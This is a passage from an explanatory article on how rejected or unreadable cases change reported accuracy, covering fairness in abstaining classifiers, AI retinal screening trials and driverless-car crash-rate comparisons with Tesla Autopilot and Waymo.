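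To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. This raises a group's accuracy if most of its margins are well above zero and lowers it if most are below zero. They prove that, for symmetrical margin distributions that meet one further condition on their shape, the effect changes from raising accuracy to lowering it when the group's initial accuracy falls below 50 percent. The worst group in CelebA was below that level before the threshold removed any predictions. That group tended to be blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

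Training the model to do well on its worst group, rather than on average, largely solved the problem. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the model rejected more cases. But this training needs group labels, which developers don't always have. The study shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often, because the researchers chose data sets with known weaknesses and selected the X-rays to make one of those weaknesses more pronounced. The models are also old now.

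Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of data. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, predicted whether people had high incomes. Rejecting the least certain predictions, about a fifth of the cases, raised one model's accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. The model also became less likely to miss a high income for white men, but more likely to do so for the other groups. The largest gap in the rate of missed high incomes, between white men and black women, widened to 40 percentage points.

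Their own method also rejects predictions that look unfair. It searches for groups that the model treats differently, then compares each person in them with similar people from other groups. This reduced the gap to 20 points, with 80 percent accuracy. On a second data set, about reoffending, the gaps narrowed less, but accuracy was the same with both methods.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) traces the problem to the training data, noting that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so their cases more often go to a person who must decide without the software's help. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most fairness checks cover only broad groups and can miss gaps between smaller ones. It proposes judging small subgroups partly by the larger groups they belong to, so that the system doesn't reject people merely because it has little data on them.

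Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. Its error rate on accepted inputs would then exclude those people.

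## How should medical trials count images that the software cannot read?

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the damage, called diabetic retinopathy, early enough. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and software can now look for disease in the photographs. Some photographs are too dark, blurred or badly framed to judge, so a screening system may include a monitor that checks image quality first and rejects unusable ones. People whose photographs it rejects leave without a diagnosis.

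A trial's results should include people whose images the software cannot read. How the trial should count them depends on what happens to them next, and the counting method can change the reported accuracy by a fraction of a point to more than 20 points.

Trials of medical tests usually report *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. When the software rejects a photograph, it neither flags nor clears the patient, so it is unclear from these definitions how to count that patient.

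### Three ways to count the same trial

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which ran in 2017 at ten US primary care practices. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to determine who had more than mild disease.

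The trial enrolled 900 people, and 892 completed it. Of these, 40 had no complete grade from the reading centre, and the software could not read the photographs of another 33. The headline sensitivity of 87.2 percent and specificity of 90.7 percent come from the remaining 819 people. At least two later reviews, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, give these percentages alongside a total of 900 participants.

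Abràmoff and colleagues report enough detail to put the 33 people back. According to the reading centre, 10 of them had the disease.

| Software's result | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Images unreadable | 10 | 23 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 208 | 644 |

The next table applies three counting rules to these 852 people. Only the first row uses the trial's own method, and the other two are calculated from the trial's counts.

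| How to count unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4% | 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5% |
| Count them as wrong | 173 ÷ 208 = 83.2% | 556 ÷ 644 = 86.3% |
| Count them as referrals to a doctor | 183 ÷ 208 = 88.0% | 556 ÷ 644 = 86.3% |

(The headline figures differ slightly from the first row because they come from a statistical model. The researchers recruited extra high-risk patients partway through the trial, and the model corrects the specificity for this.)

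Counting the unreadable cases as referrals raises sensitivity, because a referral sends all 10 people with the disease to a doctor. It lowers specificity, because it also sends the 23 people who didn't need to go. Counting the cases as wrong lowers both figures.

A sensitivity of 83.2 percent is below the trial's target of 85 percent. But the formal statistical test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval around 83.2 percent runs from about 77.5 to 87.6 percent. The system would have passed that test under all three rules.

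Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case analysis that covers the 40 people without a reference grade but not the 33 unreadable cases. They assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, which reduced the sensitivity to 80.7 percent and the specificity to 89.8 percent.

All three rules give sensitivities well below the 97 percent that a nearly identical version of the software achieved on a laboratory data set. One reason, unrelated to missing patients, is that the reading centre's photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, so the experts could find disease that the software's photographs did not show. Abràmoff and colleagues also give two causes related to the choice of inputs: newly trained staff took poorer photographs than experienced photographers, and following every enrolled patient gave less opportunity to select convenient cases.

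### When does the choice of rule matter?

The effect of the rule depends on how many people with the disease have unreadable images. If *s* is the sensitivity on readable images and *r* is the share of people with the disease whose images are readable, then

sensitivity with unreadable images counted as wrong = *s* × *r*

sensitivity with unreadable images counted as referrals = 1 − (1 − *s*) × *r*

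The sensitivities under the two rules differ by 1 − *r*. In the IDx-DR trial, *r* was 95 percent, so the difference was about 5 points. If *r* were 84 percent with the same software, the sensitivity would be 73 percent under one rule and 89 percent under the other.

The share of unreadable images depends on the imaging procedure as well as the software. In the IDx-DR trial, staff could make up to three attempts. If those failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. Among the people who eventually got a result, 64.7 percent needed only one attempt and 23.6 percent needed the drops. A clinic that allowed just one attempt would have failed to get a result for more than a third of its patients, compared with 3.9 percent in the trial.

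A comparison of two American hospital systems shows a similar effect. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven screening systems from five companies on 311,604 retinal images of US military veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Human graders had found 16.2 percent of the screening visits ungradable in Seattle and 2.5 percent in Atlanta. Atlanta used eye drops to widen every patient's pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs, while Seattle did not use the drops routinely.

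Lee and colleagues gave the systems every image, whatever its quality. For each visit, a system could either report that no referral was needed or refer the patient because of disease or unreadable images. Compared with the original human grades, sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent and specificity from 60 to 84 percent. The researchers suggest that earlier studies had better results partly because many of them removed or processed low-quality images. Their own results are now dated, and readers can't look up how a particular product did because the paper names the five companies but not which company made which system.

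This study counts unreadable images as referrals, which makes its figures harder to interpret. In Seattle, 13.7 percent of visits had a grade showing retinopathy, so more than half of the visits that should have led to a referral were counted that way because their photographs were unreadable. A system's sensitivity in Seattle therefore depends more on whether its judgments of image quality match the human graders' than on whether it finds disease. If a system read a photograph that the human grader had found unreadable, and correctly cleared the patient, the study would count that as a miss.

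The rule also affects the comparison between the cities. Lee and colleagues report that 29.95 percent of the Seattle population and 14.79 percent of the Atlanta population had retinopathy, and say this difference probably contributed to Atlanta's lower share of correct referrals. Both percentages include the ungradable visits, and without them the figures are 13.7 and 12.3 percent. Atlanta's share was lower partly because it took better photographs, which left fewer unreadable ones for the systems to refer correctly.

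One of the systems in the study missed 25.6 percent of cases of the most advanced stage of the disease, even in images that people could read. That figure comes from a smaller set of 735 visits, for which eye specialists regraded the images. Excluding unreadable images, which in many studies is the rule most favourable to the software, would therefore not make that system safe.

### The intention-to-diagnose principle

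Researchers who study medical tests call it the *intention-to-diagnose* approach when unreadable results are counted as wrong. The name comes from a similar rule in drug trials that keeps patients in the analysis even if they stop taking the drug. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, recommends this approach because leaving out indeterminate results can restrict a study to patients who are unusually easy to diagnose. Under its procedure, researchers add a third row for indeterminate results to the usual table of positive and negative results, as in the IDx-DR table above. They then count an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't.

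Schuetz and colleagues argued for the intention-to-diagnose approach in the *BMJ* in 2012, using 26 studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed arteries in the heart. Calcium deposits in an artery can make part of the scan unreadable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same studies to compare ways of counting unreadable scans. Counting them as positive gave a significantly lower specificity than leaving them out, and counting them as negative gave a lower sensitivity. The intention-to-diagnose approach lowers both, because it counts an unreadable scan as positive when the patient is healthy and as negative when the patient has the disease.

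Measured accuracy can change a lot when many results are unreadable. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* describes scans of 285 heart arteries in candidates for a new heart valve. Doctors could not evaluate 78 of the arteries. The scans classified 87 percent of arteries correctly when these 78 were left out, but 66 percent when they were included. Including them also lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56 to 27 percent, while the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95 percent. These figures are consistent with the researchers counting all 78 arteries as positive when about 8 were actually narrowed. Under the intention-to-diagnose rule, the scans would have classified only 63 percent of arteries correctly.

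How useful the scan is depends on what doctors use it for. If they use it to rule out narrowed arteries, a result showing no narrowing is as trustworthy as before, and the unreadable arteries mean only that more patients need a further test. If they use it to decide who has narrowed arteries, the 87 percent figure makes it look much better than it is.

The counting rules that Schuetz and colleagues examined are ad hoc, according to *A multinomial quadrivariate D-vine copula mixed model for meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. The alternative is to treat unreadable scans as missing data and estimate the test's accuracy with a statistical model. When *A trivariate meta-analysis* did this for the 26 heart studies, its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were close to those obtained by leaving out the unreadable scans.

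This result doesn't show that leaving out unreadable scans is harmless, because the model only estimates how well the scan distinguishes healthy arteries from narrowed ones when it produces a result. An unreadable scan is a failure of the test, not a result that the researchers lost, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner needs to know how often that happens. But the intention-to-diagnose figure isn't a realistic estimate of accuracy either. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which pools studies of the same scan, uses this approach and describes it as a worst case.

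Under STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), the main reporting guideline for such studies, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results from both the test and the reference standard. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the guideline to studies of AI. Researchers can follow this advice while using any of the three counting rules, as long as they disclose which one. The disclosure is most useful when it comes with the raw counts. The IDx-DR paper gives these counts, so readers can calculate every figure in the table of counting rules, even though the paper's headline results use only the most common rule.

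### Is a referral an error?

The best argument against counting unreadable images as wrong is that the software may be right to reject them. In the English screening programme, people with ungradable photographs can go to a hospital eye service, just like people with signs of serious disease. Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, are a common cause of poor photographs and may need an eye doctor's attention anyway, so rejecting a photograph of a clouded eye is not the same mistake as reporting that the eye is healthy. Among the 73 people missing from the IDx-DR analysis, 48 percent had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10 percent of those included.

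Counting every deferred case as an error can make a useful check look harmful. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* reports results for 5,000 clinical notes about bone and joint problems. The model alone classified 71.5 percent of them correctly. With a checking step, the system accepted 72.3 percent of the notes, deferred the rest, and classified 84.4 percent of the accepted notes correctly. If every deferred note counts as an error, the system's accuracy is 0.723 × 84.4, or 61 percent, which is lower than the model's accuracy without the check.

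But the check reduced the number of wrong answers the system accepted from about 28 to 11 per 100 notes. The model would have been right about only 38 percent of the deferred notes, so deferring them improves the overall result as long as human reviewers do better than that. If reviewers got 90 percent right, the whole process would be 86 percent accurate. That last figure is only an illustration, because the study was retrospective and didn't measure reviewers' accuracy.

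Counting every rejection as a successful referral has the opposite fault, because it assumes that the doctor never misses anything and that every patient turns up. If *f* is the share of people with the disease and unreadable images whom the fallback finds, the sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial becomes (173 + 10*f*) ÷ 208. An *f* of 0 gives the intention-to-diagnose figure of 83.2 percent, and an *f* of 1 gives the referral figure of 88.0. The realistic answer is somewhere between them. (This is the same reasoning that adds the fallback's failures to the system failure rate.)

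Abràmoff and colleagues cite evidence that *f* may be well below 1. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33, 34 and 73 percent of the disease that experts found by grading photographs. With those values, the sensitivity would be between about 85 and 87 percent. The maker of IDx-DR funded the trial and had an interest in showing that doctors miss a lot, so these figures may not be typical. Patients whose images the software cannot read may also miss the follow-up examination, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend, according to the same paper. Patients whom the software flags may miss it too, but they have been told that disease is likely.

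The argument also depends on the supply of doctors. For every 1,000 screening visits in Seattle, 162 produced unreadable images and 137 showed disease. If the clinic had referred both groups, more than half of the referrals would have been for unreadable images. In Atlanta, the figures were 25 and 123. Referral is safe if the service can see those patients soon, but in an overloaded service it may delay treatment for others.

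Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists in the late 2010s, including 200 retina specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used Google's screening software. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Nurses usually looked at the photographs first, and an ophthalmologist reviewed them later. The study also found that nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs. This means a nurse could not reliably replace the software when it gave no result, and the patient would have to wait for a specialist or come back for new photographs.

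*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger trial of Google's software in Thailand. Between December 2018 and March 2020, researchers analysed 7,651 patients and found that the software was 94.7 percent accurate in detecting disease that threatened vision. They referred 31.5 percent of the patients because of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. That total shows how much work the screening created for eye doctors, but it doesn't separate patients with signs of disease from those whose images were ungradable. A published comment on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists questions that remained open, including how objectively the software judges which images are ungradable.

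### What if the software accepts an image that people reject?

The software can reject an image as unreadable, but it can also produce a result for an image that a trained person considers too poor to grade. A trial that excludes images based on the person's judgment will then miss some of the software's riskiest answers.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022. The systems are meant to sort patients so that people grade only the visits the software flags. A visit counted as flagged if the software found disease, could not assess the images or failed for technical reasons. The final human grade was the reference standard.

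The systems' sensitivity ranged from 83.7 to 98.7 percent in the main results, which exclude visits that the human graders found ungradable. The researchers also report the sensitivity with those visits counted as cases that the software should flag. About 5,600 visits, or 2.8 percent, were ungradable, close to the rate in Atlanta. Staff in both London and Atlanta routinely widened patients' pupils. The number of ungradable visits and the last column of the table are calculated from the published figures.

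| System | Sensitivity without ungradable visits | Sensitivity with ungradable visits | People without serious disease flagged | Ungradable visits flagged (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% | about 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% | about 84% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% | about 77% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% | about 65% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% | about 56% |
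| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% | about 56% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | about 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% | about 36% |

MONA would have given an all-clear to nearly two-thirds of the patients whose photographs were too poor for a human to grade, while EyeArt would have done so for about 4 percent. England requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85 percent. Six of the eight systems meet that standard when the ungradable visits are excluded, but only three do when they are included, although these visits make up less than 3 percent of the total.

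An all-clear on an ungradable image can be correct, because the patient may have no disease and the software may have seen enough of the retina to tell. The human grades can't show whether it is, because the graders didn't reach a conclusion about these patients. A fair test would need a second examination, such as the one the reading centre provided in the IDx-DR trial, where experts found that 10 of the 33 people with unreadable images had the disease.

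The systems that flag the fewest ungradable visits also tend to flag the fewest people without serious disease. Some of this may reflect how readily each system rejects poor images, but the main results count disease, unreadable images and technical failures together, so they don't show how many of MONA's 13.5 percent or NEC's 69.5 percent were false signs of disease and how many were rejected photographs. A hospital would handle the two differently, since better cameras or eye drops could reduce the rejected photographs but not the false signs of disease.

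Rudnicka and colleagues ran the software on stored photographs, so staff could not retake those that a system rejected. In live use, the rejection rate could be lower because staff can retake poor photographs, or higher in a clinic with less experienced staff. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) counts three systems with FDA approval and warns that approval doesn't guarantee that a system is ready for everyday use. Published summaries give buyers little help with comparing rejection rates. The table in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a systematic review, lists each study's country, setting, design, software, comparison group and main finding, but not the share of images that the software could not read.

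## Do driverless-car crash rates compare cars and people under the same conditions?

Some do, but others compare very different conditions. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and a car's operating domain determines the conditions in which it drives those miles. A system that works only on motorways, in fair weather or by day drives miles on which people also crash less than average. A robotaxi that operates mainly in city centres drives in harder conditions. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares its cars with people driving in the same neighbourhoods, which usually raises the human crash rate used in the comparison. Tesla did not match conditions in this way when it published crash rates for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

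### How can a system look safer than it is?

Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on other roads. The average driver does 30 percent of their miles on motorways, and an automated system does 95 percent. (All the rates in this example are made up.)

| | Crashes per million motorway miles | Crashes per million miles on other roads | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles overall |
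|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1 | 4 | 30% | 3.10 |
| System as safe as the driver | 1 | 4 | 95% | 1.15 |
| System 50 percent worse than the driver | 1.5 | 6 | 95% | 1.73 |

The first system is exactly as safe as the driver on every road, yet its overall crash rate is 63 percent lower. The second system's overall crash rate is 44 percent lower than the driver's, even though it is more dangerous on every road.

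To correct this, researchers can work out what the human crash rate would be if people drove the system's mix of miles. Here it would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4, or 1.15 crashes per million miles. The first system's crash rate then matches the human rate, and the second's is 50 percent higher. The same method works for weather, time of day or anything else that affects risk, as long as researchers know how many crashes people had and how many miles they drove in each condition. The miles are harder to determine. Police record the road, weather and hour of each crash, but Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Benchmarks* that mileage records have much less detail.

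### Tesla's crash rates for Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver must supervise at all times. Every quarter, Tesla published the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, counting crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) converts these distances into crashes per 100 million miles for reports covering July 2018 to December 2023.

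The table gives simple averages of his quarterly figures from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. In January 2023, Tesla revised its old reports and merged two of its categories, so there are two versions of the data.

| | Original reports | Revised reports |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Without Autopilot, with active safety features | 48.7 | (merged) |
| Without Autopilot or active safety features | 69.7 | (merged) |
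| Without Autopilot, all cars | (not reported) | 71.3 |

In the original reports, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43 percent lower than for Teslas with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But Goodall notes that before November 2022, people used Autopilot almost only on motorways. The reports therefore compare motorway driving with driving on all roads.

A modest difference in crash rates between roads could produce that 43 percent. If Teslas without Autopilot did half their miles off the motorway, a crash rate on those other roads about 2.5 times the motorway rate would account for Autopilot's entire advantage. If they did 70 percent of their miles there, a ratio of 2.1 would be enough. Drivers can also switch Autopilot off when the road gets difficult, and those who use it often may differ from other drivers in age or habits. Goodall says that naturalistic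 driving studies, which record how people drive day to day, can partly correct for the difference in roads.

Comparing Autopilot with all American drivers would make the problem worse than it is in Tesla's own comparison, which at least uses similar cars and one definition of a crash. Goodall says national crash rates are often not comparable because people drive in different environments, their cars differ in age, and the definition of a crash varies.

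The revision merged the two categories of driving without Autopilot. The merged crash rate should be between the original rates of 48.7 and 69.7, and probably near the lower end, because Tesla's emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive. In an earlier study of various makes of car brought in for servicing, 93 percent of front crash prevention systems were on. But the merged rate is 71.3, and in 8 of the 11 quarters it is higher than both original rates. The revision therefore increased Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43 to 62 percent, although Autopilot's own crash rate hardly changed. Goodall considers several explanations for the high merged rate, including a different way of classifying crashes and missing data, but says that Tesla has not released enough information to choose between them.

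### How does Waymo match its cars with human drivers?

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they drive without anyone behind the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million of Waymo's "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver on board. Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower.

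In the current comparison, Waymo's researchers start with police records of human crashes in the counties where the robotaxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the estimated miles all such vehicles drove on those streets. They also raise the number of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, about 32 percent are not reported to the police.

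A county average would still be a poor match, because robotaxis go where customers want to go. Chen and colleagues, who work at Waymo, therefore divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weight the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there:

matched human rate = sum over all cells of (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

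For example, in a hypothetical county, people crash 8 times per million miles in the city centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average for the county is 3.2. If a robotaxi does half its driving in the centre, the matched human rate, for people who drive the same mix of places, is 5.0. A robotaxi that crashes 4 times per million miles therefore has a rate 25 percent above the county average but 20 percent below the matched human rate.

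Chen and colleagues applied this adjustment to 21.9 million miles driven by Waymo cars up to June 2024. The size of the adjustment depends on the severity of the crashes counted.

| County | Change in the human crash rate after matching by place |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10 to 47% higher |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 12 to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles | 7% lower to 34% higher |

Matching generally raises the human crash rate. Waymo's miles were concentrated in commercial areas and on routes between dense parts of the city, while a larger share of human driving was in residential areas. Dense city driving is harder, so without the adjustment Waymo's cars would have looked worse than they were. Los Angeles is a partial exception, since matching made no clear difference there for serious or fatal crashes.

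The adjustment depends on the quality of the mileage data. Traffic counts for some minor roads are missing, and police don't always record a crash's exact location, so the researchers chose fairly large cells. Within a cell, Waymo's cars may still use busier or quieter streets than people do.

Time of day also matters because human crash rates are higher late at night. In San Francisco, where Chen and colleagues had hourly mileage estimates from 2016, matching by time alone changed the human rate by between −2 and +16 percent. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a new source of mileage data to match by hour and day of the week. Waymo (2026) reports that, when place, day and hour were all matched over 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had. Of these avoided crashes, 189 (53 percent) were between 8 p.m.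 and 4 a.m., which is a third of the day.

### Waymo's latest results

Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, up to June 2026. It adjusts the human crash rates for location but not for time of day. The table shows crashes with any reported injury.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles (matched) | Difference |
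|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rates are fairly similar across the five cities, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's percentage advantage therefore depends heavily on the human rate. Its San Francisco cars' advantage would shrink from 90 to 66 percent if they were compared with Phoenix drivers instead of San Francisco drivers.

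Some of the difference between cities may come from how fully people and police report injuries, which Waymo says can vary by place. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are harder to overlook, and human drivers' rate of those is only 46 percent higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. But San Francisco's rate of serious injuries is nearly four times as high as Phoenix's, so some of the difference is probably real. Many of those injured may be pedestrians and cyclists, whose crashes often don't set off an airbag.

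The overall result doesn't depend on any one of these choices. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Removing the largest location adjustment that Chen and colleagues found, 47 percent, would reduce the advantage in San Francisco from 90 to 85 percent. For airbag crashes, where Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting, the advantage is also 82 percent.

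Serious injuries are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human rate would give, or 55 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes, where people would have had about 58. In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction because its cars had no such crashes. The Atlanta result is weak evidence because, by the rule for tests without errors, no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the same rule gives an upper limit of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them.

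### What did independent researchers find?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit, describes its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took crash reports that companies had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 percent met that standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars driving themselves without human supervision.

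The study found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than people's in the same places. For injury crashes alone, it was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The study rests on fewer crashes, and allowing for chance, the 68 percent could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The researchers also had to judge which crashes people would report, which adds uncertainty. If they had counted 50 percent more crashes for Waymo, the difference would have been 52 percent.

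The IIHS results vary more by city than Waymo's do. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4 percent higher, based on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. This is plausible because, as Chen and colleagues note, California requires agencies to send the state only crashes with injuries, and some send few or none of the others. Human crashes would then be missing from the comparison, although this could also affect Los Angeles. A failure to match the human rate to the places where Waymo drives might also explain part of the San Francisco result. If the IIHS used city-wide human rates, raising San Francisco's by the 10 to 47 percent that Chen and colleagues found would make Waymo's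 rate there 41 to 56 percent lower than the human rate.

The IIHS study is independent evidence, since its researchers sorted the crashes themselves. But it relied on mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and its lead author, Eric Teoh, had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff.

### Are average drivers the right comparison?

The human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A Waymo car could be safer than this average and still be less safe than a careful, sober driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its service changes current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. In other research, it has compared its cars with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but that research did not compare crash rates.

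Older cars also raise the human rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with only the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. Waymo's newer cars therefore account for very little of its advantage.

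Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar results for airbag deployments and injuries support Waymo's reply.

In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its site on the most severe outcomes, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. Its advantage in the 7.1-million-mile study was larger for injuries than for police-reported crashes, so the change draws attention to its more favourable results. But there is a good reason for the change, because people fail to report most minor crashes, which makes the human rate for them unreliable. Waymo still publishes its minor-crash rates as a download.

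Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, a limit that no reweighting can remove. The cities where they drive also get little snow, and the hub still leaves out freeways because Waymo has too few miles on them. Waymo's results are therefore evidence about how its cars compare with people on the surface streets of these cities, but not on snowy freeways.

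### How do stops and bad weather affect the count?

If a Waymo car stops as a fallback at the limits of its operating domain and someone runs into it, the company's crash rate includes the crash. The rate leaves out other problems the stopped car causes for people, such as a long delay at a blocked junction.

Rear-end crashes provide some evidence on whether these stops are dangerous. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IIHS found that self-driving cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. In Waymo's latest data, injuries are 48 percent less common than for human drivers in front-to-rear crashes and 96 percent less common in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and a sixth of those expected from human drivers.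 People run into the self-driving cars less often than they run into one another, and they would probably do so more often if the cars often stopped where other drivers didn't expect it. However, Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes.

Waymo leaves out of its crash rate any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, and any crash in which its car was legally parked. Police data on human crashes leave out such vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but neither rate would include a car that makes two others collide and drives on. Miles count as driverless even when a remote worker is advising the car.

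Bad weather can skew the comparison. If a company takes its cars off the road during a storm, they record no miles or crashes, while the human rate for the year still includes everyone who drove in the storm. The effect is probably small. If 2 percent of human miles were in storms and people crashed three times as often there, the human rate would be 4 percent too high. That can't explain an 82 percent difference, but it could matter for a system that is only slightly safer than people.

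When a Level 2 system leaves its domain, the driver usually takes over, perhaps a second or two before a crash. Whether the crash counts against the system then depends on how long after the handover crashes are still attributed to it. US federal rules require a report if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. Without such a rule, a system's recorded crash rate could be lower simply because it switched off just before impact.

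### Why can't official reports rank the companies?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why two public data sources that look like safety rankings cannot show which self-driving system is safest. The first comes from California, which has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, occasions when the automation stops driving or a person takes over. The second comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies across the United States to report crashes since 2021.

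A company's disengagement rate depends on where and how it tests. One company might drive on quiet suburban roads and another in San Francisco at rush hour. A cautious company might tell its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, which would raise its disengagement rate while making its tests safer. The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since changed its rules, so even one company's reports from different years may not be comparable.

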